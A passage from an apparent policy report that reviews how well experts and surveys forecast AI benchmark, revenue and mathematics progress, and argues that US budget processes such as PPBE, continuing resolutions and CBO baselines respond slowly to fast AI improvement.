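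*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than simple statistical extrapolations. The paper adds that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models' forecasts with people's. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* drew a straight line through the models' scores and estimated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably had. Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters,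 objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models have only caught up with how people performed then. This is a fair objection to the claim of parity, but it does little to weaken the extrapolation, which was about when the measured scores would meet.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same rule means assuming that it will keep doubling at the same rate. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the Forecasting Research Institute's research, applies the rule to driverless cars in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and Mayland judged that their share was doubling every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert in the same survey said 7.3% for 2027. Mayland suspects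 that the experts gave too little weight to the need to manufacture the cars and get permission city by city. The trend rule produced a lower forecast than the experts did in this case, so the belief that experts always lag behind exponentials is the wrong reason to rely on it.

### A survey of people who expected rapid progress

The 2022 forecasters may have done badly on AI because few of them took rapid progress seriously. A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, is a good test of this explanation because most of its participants did take it seriously. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of that year. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. About 73%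 had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
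| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. The participants correctly expected a large jump on every benchmark, and only their Cybench forecast was far off. But some of the accuracy is luck, because two errors partly cancelled. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The RE-Bench result is also less reliable than it looks, since it comes from one model and five of the benchmark's seven problems.

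Forecasts of revenue were much less accurate. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer for the five benchmarks, close to the expected 80%, compared with 58% for revenue.

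Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of the correct figure is about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from participants expecting too little growth. Many wrote that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

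Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario of very fast AI progress, reports its own staff's results in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The staff forecast Cybench well, but some did worst on SWE-Bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

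The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It tried to recruit experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, rather than people who sign up for a survey through an AI newsletter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 such experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. They answer new questions every month, as do a group of superforecasters and a sample of the American public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

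In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, this time meaning the length of task that an AI model can complete with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

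The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implied that progress would slow to its long-run pace, whether or not they calculated it that way. Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019. At the faster rates METR had published in January, 1.5 hours would grow to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year (using the rate since 2023) or about 11 hours (using the rate since 2024). METR calculated those rates for a 50% success rate, but the trends at 50% and 80% have been similar.

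They expected even slower progress in later years. The median expert thought models would not reach a time horizon of eight hours until 2030, but doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours gets there in September 2027. The time horizon would have to double less than once every two years to go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Medians for separate questions don't always reflect any one person's view, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

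The panel also underestimated progress on other benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This result shouldn't count for too much because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The panel missed by more on FrontierMath, which has hundreds of problems. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, but the best score was 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's review of the panel's forecasts and his own, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

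Todd also counts AI's use at work as an underestimate, because most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%. That verdict is doubtful because Murphy and colleagues had told the panel that the share was 2% in late 2024, and economists later revised that estimate to about 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues give the revised figure as the midpoint of a wide range, so it is rough, but it suggests that use rose by about 40%, when the forecasters had expected it to double. Their forecast was too low because their starting figure was too low, even though they overestimated growth.

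### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September of that year, asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one of the other six. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

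Two of the problems were solved within 15 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a solution to the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked it out with the company's AI model, Claude, and wrote it as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

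LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Recognition took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. Comparing "20% by 2030" with "November 2026" is therefore unfair to the experts. A forecaster who read the rules would have given 2027 a probability close to zero regardless of what AI could do. Mayland read them and gave it 2%, and he called the discovery "super satisfying" because it would help his Brier score. The experts' 10% for 2027 will probably turn out to be too high. Tournaments reward people for predicting how a question will resolve, which may have little to do with what a government wants to know.

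International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize, since it wrote its rules before anyone expected AI to help. LEAP's rules also require a panel of mathematicians to agree that the solution probably could not have been produced without AI. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. If it holds up, the panel might find it hard to agree that AI was probably necessary. Navier–Stokes may be the better candidate for settling the question.

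The forecasters' reasons are more revealing than their numbers. Many of those with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, but many also argued that the current kind of AI could not do this sort of mathematics, because the problems need new concepts and AI only recombines known techniques. That argument turned out to be wrong within about a year. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, found similar doubts. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

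Even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Ten per cent was a defensible forecast for a period of a few months, and a single event can't show that it was wrong. Still, specialists in the subject were as surprised as anyone.

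### Where the errors came from

Some forecasters had a trend available and didn't use it, most clearly on Cybench. When Epoch AI read participants' written explanations, it found that some had said the benchmark looked hard without extending its past scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which was a reasonable guess about incentives but turned out wrong. Many low forecasts for the Millennium problems relied on a similar shortcut. One solution in 25 years is a sensible base rate for human mathematicians, but it is little guide to how a new kind of solver will do when its scores on other mathematics are climbing every few months. However, forecasters can't extrapolate directly from benchmark scores to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They have to judge how much one implies about the other, and there is no simple rule for doing so.

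More often, the forecasters knew the trend but doubted that it would last. Todd explains that in early 2025 AI had been improving faster for about a year and nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would continue or fall back, so many of Todd's forecasts landed halfway between the two. The faster pace continued. LEAP's time-horizon forecast and the revenue forecasts of two- or threefold growth followed the same pattern. These forecasters accepted that AI was growing exponentially, but they assumed that the growth rate itself would change gradually and expected an unusual rate to drift back to normal.

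That is hard to call irrational, because unusual growth rates often do return to normal, and the participants who expected SWE-Bench Verified to keep climbing steeply overshot. In December 2024, in a remark quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. But a forecaster who always averages an old, slow trend with a new, fast one will underestimate progress every time it speeds up. Forecasters do adjust. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the same experts raised their average estimate of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

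Exponential growth bias in the psychologists' sense seems to have played a smaller part. Todd describes one error that resembles it. On a hard benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd had corrected this by the end of 2025. Forecasters who check their predictions against results can find and fix such a mistake, which the Swiss students had no chance to do.

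Forecasts about things other than benchmarks were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The AI Digest participants gave only a 30% chance to OpenAI raising its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons to "high", which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The AI Digest participants forecast FrontierMath almost exactly but were wrong by half about revenue. Epoch AI suspects that they had too little good data on AI's effects outside benchmarks to extrapolate from. Governments could collect more of this data, and most of their decisions about AI depend on its effects on safety, work and public opinion.

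## Annual budgets and the Pentagon's planning cycle

Even a government with perfect data on AI would need money to act on it, and governments commit most of their money long before they spend it. The US federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September. By law, the president sends Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February before the fiscal year starts, and Congress has until the end of September to pass appropriations, the laws that allow agencies to spend. Agencies start work on their requests the previous spring, so the officials drafting them are planning for needs at least about 18 months away, and they usually begin with last year's figure.

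### The case for small steps

Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale, gave the classic defence of making policy by small adjustments in a 1959 article, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". He contrasted two methods. With the "root" method, an official sets out all the goals, lists every policy that might achieve them, works out the consequences and picks the best. With the "branch" method, the official compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, chooses one, and tries again when the results come in. Lindblom thought that officials nearly always use the branch method, whatever the textbooks recommend, and that they are right to. Political scientists call this method incrementalism.

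Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, applied the argument to budgets. The federal budget was then about $70 billion, and the budget document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of printed committee hearings. Nobody could compare every use of the money with every other. Splitting the work among subcommittees helps, but each subcommittee develops its own goals, and somebody still has to coordinate them. An official who starts from last year's figure has to think only about the part that changes.

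Small steps also make it easier to agree. Two legislators can both vote for a sales tax for different reasons, but if they first had to agree on its purpose, they might never get to the vote. Policymakers also don't have to foresee every effect. In one of Lindblom's examples, a president proposes a large highway programme and ignores its effects on toll roads, car design and church attendance. The toll-road authorities complain while the bill is in Congress, and the churches look for a remedy years later, when they notice that people are out driving on Sundays.

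This part of the argument depends on having enough time. Lindblom accepted that a decade might pass before anyone acted on a neglected concern. That delay is tolerable when the concern is church attendance, but it would be a very long time to wait for someone to notice a problem with AI.

Wildavsky (1964), in *Politics of the Budgetary Process*, described how the method worked in Washington. Every agency had a "base", the spending that everyone expected to continue, and each year's argument was about a small increase or cut and whether the agency was getting its fair share. He saw budgeting as a political process that settles whose preferences prevail. If every programme had to justify its existence each year, its opponents could keep reopening fights they had already lost. Small changes are also easier to undo. An agency that gets 5% too much this year can get less next year, but a programme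 that Congress abolishes by mistake loses its staff.

Budgeting from zero, the alternative to adjusting last year's budget, has a poor record. When the Department of Agriculture tried it in 1962, Wildavsky and Arthur Hammond interviewed the people who did the work and found that it had taken a great deal of time and changed almost nothing. Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015) concludes that Lindblom's strategy as a whole has almost vanished, but that its main shortcuts are thriving in applied fields, often combined with the formal optimisation that Lindblom distrusted.

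Budgets that start from last year's figure make it hard to fund new needs created by AI. An office that has never tested AI models has no testing budget from last year to build on and no testing staff to argue for one.

### A rule for predicting requests

In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky turned the account into equations and tested them on the budgets of 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. In their simplest rule, an agency asks for a fixed multiple $b$ of the appropriation it received last year, plus an error term for whatever was unusual about the year:

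$$\text{request}_t = b \times \text{appropriation}_{t-1} + \text{error}_t$$

Congress then grants a fixed fraction $c$ of the request, again with an error term:

$$\text{appropriation}_t = c \times \text{request}_t + \text{error}_t$$

Suppose an agency received $100 million last year. If $b$ is 1.08 and $c$ is 0.97, it asks for $108 million and gets about $105 million, apart from the errors. Rules of this kind fitted most of the agencies closely, with correlations generally above 0.9. An agency's multiples sometimes shifted to a new level, and many of these shifts came after Eisenhower took office in 1953, when the presidency changed party for the first time in 20 years.

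Under this rule, incremental budgeting is exponential rather than linear. With the multiples above, the agency's budget doubles about every 15 years, but the same formula would allow an agency to double its request every year. Budgets grow gradually because the multiples are close to 1 and rarely change.

A high correlation is also weaker evidence for small steps than it looks. When a budget mostly rises over the years, last year's figure will predict this year's quite well even if there are some large jumps on the way. US spending on space flight is a good example. NASA's appropriation rose about tenfold between fiscal 1960 and 1965, to pay for the Moon landings. Yet from 1948 to 2012 the correlation between one year's space budget and the next was 0.95, according to Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*

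### Long calm and sudden jumps

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner avoided this problem by looking at percentage changes instead of levels. For their 2005 book, they took about 60 categories of US federal spending over half a century, adjusted for inflation, and plotted how often annual changes of each size occurred. If budgets were adjusting to many small independent influences, the plot should resemble a bell curve. The actual plot had a much taller peak, because most changes were tiny, and much longer tails, because a few were enormous. Moderate changes were scarcer than in a bell curve.

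Epp and Baumgartner updated the plot to 2012, with 66 categories and 3,831 annual changes. One measure of the shape, l-kurtosis, is 0.123 for a bell curve and rises as the peak gets taller and the tails fatter. For the US budget it was 0.621. Researchers have since found the same shape in several other Western countries. Some also claimed that the changes follow a power law, a precise mathematical relation between the size of a change and its frequency. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warned that the usual graphs can mislead researchers into seeing one. The distribution has fat tails whether or not it follows a power law.

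Jones and Baumgartner call the pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning that policy changes little for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. They attribute it partly to limited attention, because Congress and the president can deal seriously with only a few subjects at a time. Specialists handle the rest with minor adjustments until a crisis or a new argument pushes a subject to the top. The other cause is friction. A bill has to get through committees, both houses and the president's office, so a mild case for change produces no change. Pressure builds until it is strong enough to overcome these obstacles, and by then there is a lot to correct. If friction matters, changes should become more uneven the more stages a proposal has to pass. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found this in the United States, Belgium and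 Denmark.

Some of the jumps have more ordinary causes. Spending on disaster relief rises sharply after a hurricane and then falls back, so its correlation from one year to the next is only 0.20. Epp and Baumgartner ranked all the annual changes from the deepest cut to the biggest increase and counted the top and bottom tenths as punctuations. Within a year, 49% of these punctuations were reversed by at least a tenth of the original change, and 28% by at least half. The overall shape remained when they removed the categories most likely to distort it.

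For AI, this pattern is less reassuring than the one Wildavsky described. Officials who start from last year's figure may be right in most years, but the same habit and friction mean that when funding does change, it changes late, by a large amount, and often only briefly.

### From a need to a contract

The Pentagon builds its annual budget from multi-year plans rather than simply adding a few per cent to last year's. In the early 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced a system meant to derive the budget from strategy, with explicit comparisons between alternatives and costs projected several years ahead. This system, which was close to the "root" method that Lindblom distrusted, developed into the planning, programming, budgeting and execution process (PPBE). In planning, senior officials set priorities. In programming, the Army, Navy, Air Force and other parts of the department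 turn those priorities into five-year spending plans. Budgeting turns the first year of each plan into a detailed request to Congress, and execution is the spending itself.

Suppose an Army unit realises in January 2022 that it needs AI software to summarise foreign-language reports, and the software has to be a new programme with its own budget line. The earliest budget that could include it was the one for fiscal 2024. In the table, the dates from March 2023 to March 2024 are the actual dates for that budget. The others follow the usual schedule, except the contract date, which assumes about four months of bidding after the money arrives.

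| Date | Step | Months since the need appeared |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | The unit identifies the need while the Army is writing its plan for 2024 to 2028 | 0 |
| July 2022 | The Army sends its plan to the Office of the Secretary of Defense for review | 6 |
| Late November 2022 | The White House budget office returns the Pentagon's draft budget with changes | 10 |
| 9 March 2023 | The president sends Congress the budget request, about a month late | 14 |
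| 1 October 2023 | The fiscal year begins without an appropriation | 21 |
| 22 December 2023 | The president signs the annual defence policy law, which authorises programmes but provides no money | 23 |
| 23 March 2024 | The president signs the defence appropriation | 26 |
| April 2024 | The budget office releases the money, and it reaches the Army's programme office | 27 |
| August 2024 | The Army signs a contract and commits the first dollar | 31 |

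Fourteen of the 31 months pass inside the executive branch, 12 in Congress and five after the appropriation. Even so, this project is fortunate, because the unit noticed its need early enough in the year, the Army ranked it above other claims, and nobody cut it. If the unit had noticed the need in August 2022, a month after the Army sent in its plan, it would normally have had to wait for the next budget. The table also leaves out the separate procedure the Pentagon used at the time to approve military requirements, which could add many months.

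OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at about the time the White House was returning its changes. It released GPT-4 five days after the president sent the budget request to Congress. Whoever specified the software in January 2022 had not used either one. At METR's long-run rate, a doubling every seven months, the length of task that AI could complete grew more than 20-fold between the time the need was identified and the time the contract was signed.

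The budget process can respond too slowly to AI even if everyone involved correctly judges how fast it is improving. An Army planner who expected something like ChatGPT would still have had to enter a figure for it by July 2022, and could have changed that figure later only by persuading each subsequent office in the process.

The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) supports this reading. Congress set up the commission in 2021 to examine the process, and its members and staff conducted more than 400 interviews over two years. One of the most consistent complaints was that the process is too slow to respond to new threats and technologies. According to the report, the services also usually write their spending plans before the official guidance meant to shape them is final. When this happens, the Pentagon does the work of comprehensive planning without getting much of the benefit.

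### Stopgap funding

In the example, nearly six months of the delay came after the fiscal year began. Congress last passed all its regular appropriations on time for fiscal 1997. When it misses the deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at about last year's rate. These laws generally prohibit the Pentagon from starting new projects or increasing production of existing weapons.

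Under a continuing resolution, last year's budget, normally a starting point for discussion, becomes the legal limit. In October 2023, an Army office that was already paying for an older translation system could go on paying for it, while the office with the better idea had to wait. The ban on new projects keeps the Pentagon from beginning one that Congress is about to reject, but it also favours technology the government already has.

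A long delay also distorts spending once the money arrives. Offices must commit their operating funds by 30 September or lose them. After a six-month continuing resolution, they have six months left to commit any increase over last year's budget and whatever they held back while the total was uncertain. The Commission on PPBE Reform reports that offices rush to spend at the end of the fiscal year and that some of the money goes to low priorities.

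Late appropriations can even leave planners without a figure from the previous year. In March 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in a statement carried by Joint Base San Antonio that the Pentagon was less than a week from publishing its fiscal 2025 request and still had no appropriation for 2024, which was "more than five months late and counting." She called a return to predictable funding the most important budget reform for her generation. Members of Congress don't need to understand exponential growth to see that a late budget delays new projects. Budgets are late because the parties disagree about what should be in them, and a deadline gives each side something to bargain with.

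### Why Congress keeps the controls

The Constitution allows the government to spend money only as Congress has provided by law. Congress's control would mean little if the Pentagon could obtain money for one purpose and spend it on another, so Congress approves defence spending in thousands of separate lines and limits the movement of money between them. Keeping the same lines each year also lets a legislator with a small staff compare this year's request with last year's and ask about the differences.

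Appropriators have reason to distrust the Pentagon's accounts. In every department-wide audit from the first in 2018 up to 2025, auditors could not give an opinion because the department could not supply enough evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* (2024) quotes a warning in the statement accompanying the 2024 defence appropriation that "caution is paramount" in relaxing financial controls while the audits continue to fail. Someone who holds this view can accept every METR estimate and still oppose relaxing the controls.

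A slow process also gives fashionable ideas time to fade. With AI, waiting has a further advantage, because the same money buys a much better system a year later. The Army would probably have regretted signing a five-year contract in January 2022 for software built on the models of that time. But that advantage depends on choosing the product late, and the budget process requires a detailed description of the purchase two years in advance, then delays the purchase itself.

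The Pentagon can move some money within the year. Programme managers can shift small sums between existing projects without asking Congress, which is called below-threshold reprogramming. Starting a new programme with reprogrammed money requires approval from the congressional defence committees. Congress also lets the secretary of defense transfer a limited total between accounts. In fiscal 2024 the limit was about $6 billion, less than 1% of the defence appropriation. Congress can also pass an emergency funding law at any time.

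These routes can be fast when senior people push. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mostly drones, within two years. The request for fiscal 2024 had gone to Congress five months before, but the Pentagon still obtained about $500 million for that year. The first systems reached troops in May 2024, nine months after the announcement, compared with 31 months in the example. The comparison overstates Replicator's speed, because it bought drones that companies were already making, and by the two-year deadline the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds instead of thousands. Replicator also needed a deputy secretary's personal attention, which only a few projects a year can get, as Jones and Baumgartner's theory would suggest.

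Other countries combine legislative control with more room to adjust. According to comparisons reproduced by the Commission on PPBE Reform, Canadian agencies can typically carry forward up to 5% of their operating money and 20% of their capital money. German ministries can move up to 20% of the funds in one budget chapter to another without the finance ministry's approval. Australia plans 20% more purchases than it has money for, so that if one project stalls, another is ready to use its funds. It reviews the list of purchases twice a year. Long planning periods, however, are common. China's armed forces also work to plans of five years or more, so the five-year plan alone can't explain why the Pentagon would fall behind them.

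### The 2024 reform proposals

In its final report, published on 6 March 2024, the commission made 28 recommendations. The most ambitious was to replace PPBE with a new "Defense Resourcing System". Senior officials would issue one guidance document each February, based on continuous analysis and war games, and the services would then submit a single combined document instead of a five-year plan and a separate budget estimate. The commission also wanted to organise the budget by purpose, such as tactical aviation, rather than mainly by stage of a product's life (research, procurement, and operation and maintenance), as it is now. The current division suits tanks better than software, which developers keep changing after people start using it.

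The new system would not shorten the early part of the cycle much. Guidance would come out in February of the year before the budget goes to Congress, 20 months before the fiscal year starts. The Army unit's need would still have had to be in the plan by mid-2022.

Most of the time saved would come later, from proposals that would loosen the rules once the year has begun:

- The Pentagon could carry 5% of its operating funds into a second year.
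- The limits on small reprogrammings would rise in line with budget growth since 2003. Later, the Pentagon could move up to 1.5% of an account, depending on the type of account.
- Congress would merge some budget lines, so that a manager could change a purchase without moving money between them.
- Under a continuing resolution, the Pentagon could begin a new project if the president had requested it and the House and Senate, or their appropriations committees, had approved it.

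The last of these would have helped the Army unit. Both appropriations committees had approved their defence bills by the end of July 2023. If both bills had included the software, the project could have started in October 2023 instead of late March. Starting six months earlier would have cut AI's growth during the lag by a factor of nearly two at METR's long-run rate, or about three at the rate it reported in November 2026. That is a large gain for a rule that leaves the decisions with the committees, although they could no longer change their minds.

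Many of the proposals require action by Congress. The commission drafted legal text for four of them, including the carry-over and the higher reprogramming limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that others may also require changes in law or in how Congress works.

By the time the final report appeared, the Pentagon had drawn up plans to carry out 13 recommendations from the commission's interim report. In March 2025 Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of fiscal 2025 instead of a regular defence appropriation, but it allowed the Pentagon to begin some new projects, which is similar to what the commission had proposed. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to the separate procedure for approving joint military requirements. Neither step altered the annual cycle. The commission hoped that the new budget structure would first appear in the request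 for fiscal 2028, which is due in February 2027. It is unclear how many of the 28 recommendations are in force in late 2026.

### How slowly the government takes up AI

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) gathers evidence that the US government uses AI less than the private sector does. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Neither measure is very good, since job advertisements show whom an organisation wants to hire and employees may not admit to using AI. But the two agree, and various officials had also described adoption as slow.

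The evidence doesn't fit neatly with a story in which the Pentagon's budget process is the main obstacle. By Vaintrob's account, the Department of Defense held between 70% and 90% of federal AI contracts, although it has historically accounted for a minority of federal spending on information technology. The department with the most elaborate planning process was the largest buyer. Civilian agencies, most of which don't use PPBE, were further behind. (Contracts are an imperfect measure too, because the military buys things like image analysis for drones that a pensions office would never need.)

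Most of the causes Vaintrob lists would remain even if every budget passed on time. Agencies have few technical staff, old computer systems, badly organised data and complicated purchasing rules. Incentives may matter as much, because an official who tries a new AI tool gets the blame if it leaks personal data but very little reward if it saves money. That gives officials good reason to wait, however fast METR's graph shows AI improving.

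When a product needs no new budget line, adoption can be quick. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini model to about three million military and civilian staff. The Army unit in the example could have begun summarising reports that week without a programme of its own, if the site's security rules allowed it. When the government buys access to a commercial model, the supplier also upgrades it, so the government is not stuck with the version it first requested. But a nearly free first year is an effective way to make customers dependent, and Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to escape oversight.

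Vaintrob also argues that if a government stays a fixed time behind the private sector, the gap between them will grow as AI improves. This is true of the absolute difference between what their systems can do. Under steady exponential growth, however, a fixed lag keeps the ratio constant, and the ratio increases only if growth accelerates or the government falls further behind. In either case, a regulator two years behind the companies it supervises would be at a serious disadvantage.

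Vaintrob warns that if agencies go slowly now, they might later introduce advanced AI in a hurry after a crisis or a change of priorities, with little time for testing and few staff who understand it. Gradual adoption would be safer if it began early, because agencies could learn on low-risk tasks. Lindblom would have recognised this as a case for small steps. The history of federal budgets makes a rushed introduction plausible, and Congress can provide money faster than it can fix the rest of the problem. A large emergency appropriation could pay for the software within weeks, but agencies would still have to recruit and vet people who know how to test it.

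## The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projections

Annual appropriations cover only about a quarter of federal spending. Most of the rest goes on pensions, health care and interest, which continue without a yearly vote. For a view of the whole budget, Congress relies on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that projects spending, revenue and the economy ten years ahead. In its February 2026 projections, CBO assumed that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This estimate is easier to defend than one would think from METR's graph, which makes it look absurdly small.

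### What a baseline is for

A baseline is an official projection of the economy or budget under existing law, and a 1974 act requires CBO to produce one. *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (Towner 2026) sets out the main conventions. CBO assumes that most temporary tax cuts will expire on schedule, even when everyone expects Congress to extend them, and that the spending Congress votes on each year will grow with inflation. The baseline can therefore differ a lot from what Congress is likely to do.

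Congress measures proposals against this projection. When a committee approves a bill, CBO estimates how much it would add to deficits over the next ten years, and legislators call this estimate the bill's score. A bad score can keep a bill from passing. Under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority, Congress first limits the bill's effect on the deficit, and sponsors often shorten or drop provisions to stay within those limits.

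A determined majority can get around the baseline. In 2025, Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against an alternative baseline in which the 2017 tax cuts never expired, which made extending them appear to cost nothing. Measured against the usual baseline, the law added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits for 2026 to 2035, including its economic effects and the extra interest.

CBO's assumption about AI carries over into the scores, because a conventional estimate holds the size of the economy fixed. The score for a bill to speed up the use of AI in business would leave out any growth the bill caused. CBO also projects unemployment of between 4.2% and 4.6% for the whole decade, so a bill to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI would look cheap but hardly worth passing, because few people would be expected to need the programme.

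### A forecast fixed in December

The projections CBO published on 11 February 2026 reflect trade policy as of 20 November 2025, economic developments up to 3 December and tax and spending laws up to 14 January. CBO usually publishes a baseline twice a year. In 2025 it published only one, in January, so for 13 months Congress worked from projections older than METR's first paper on time horizons.

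The CBO has good reasons to hold its assumptions fixed. The economic forecast feeds into estimates for every tax and programme, and updating them takes weeks. If the baseline changed every month, a bill could meet its deficit limit in June and exceed it in July even if its text stayed the same.

Fixed assumptions do go out of date, though. CBO had assumed that foreign exporters would absorb about 5% of the cost of the new US tariffs. By May, newer research suggested that the share had reached 10% to 15% by late 2025, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026). CBO also hadn't finished analysing the economic effects of the conflict with Iran. On tariffs, at least, its staff had better information than the official projections contained, as one would expect if slow procedures were the problem.

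That explanation works less well for AI. CBO updates its short-term forecast more often than its ten-year one, and CBO (2026) made only small changes between September 2025 and January 2026. CBO had also been considering AI since at least December 2024, when it published *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, which called the direction, size and timing of the budget effects uncertain. A summary by the House Budget Committee quotes CBO comparing AI's potential with that of the steam engine and electrification. CBO's economists chose a small number even though they knew that AI might be very important.

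A later cut-off date might not have changed the projection much either, however fast time horizons were growing, because output in 2036 depends more on how quickly businesses adopt AI models than on what the best model could do on a particular day.

### Where a tenth of a point goes

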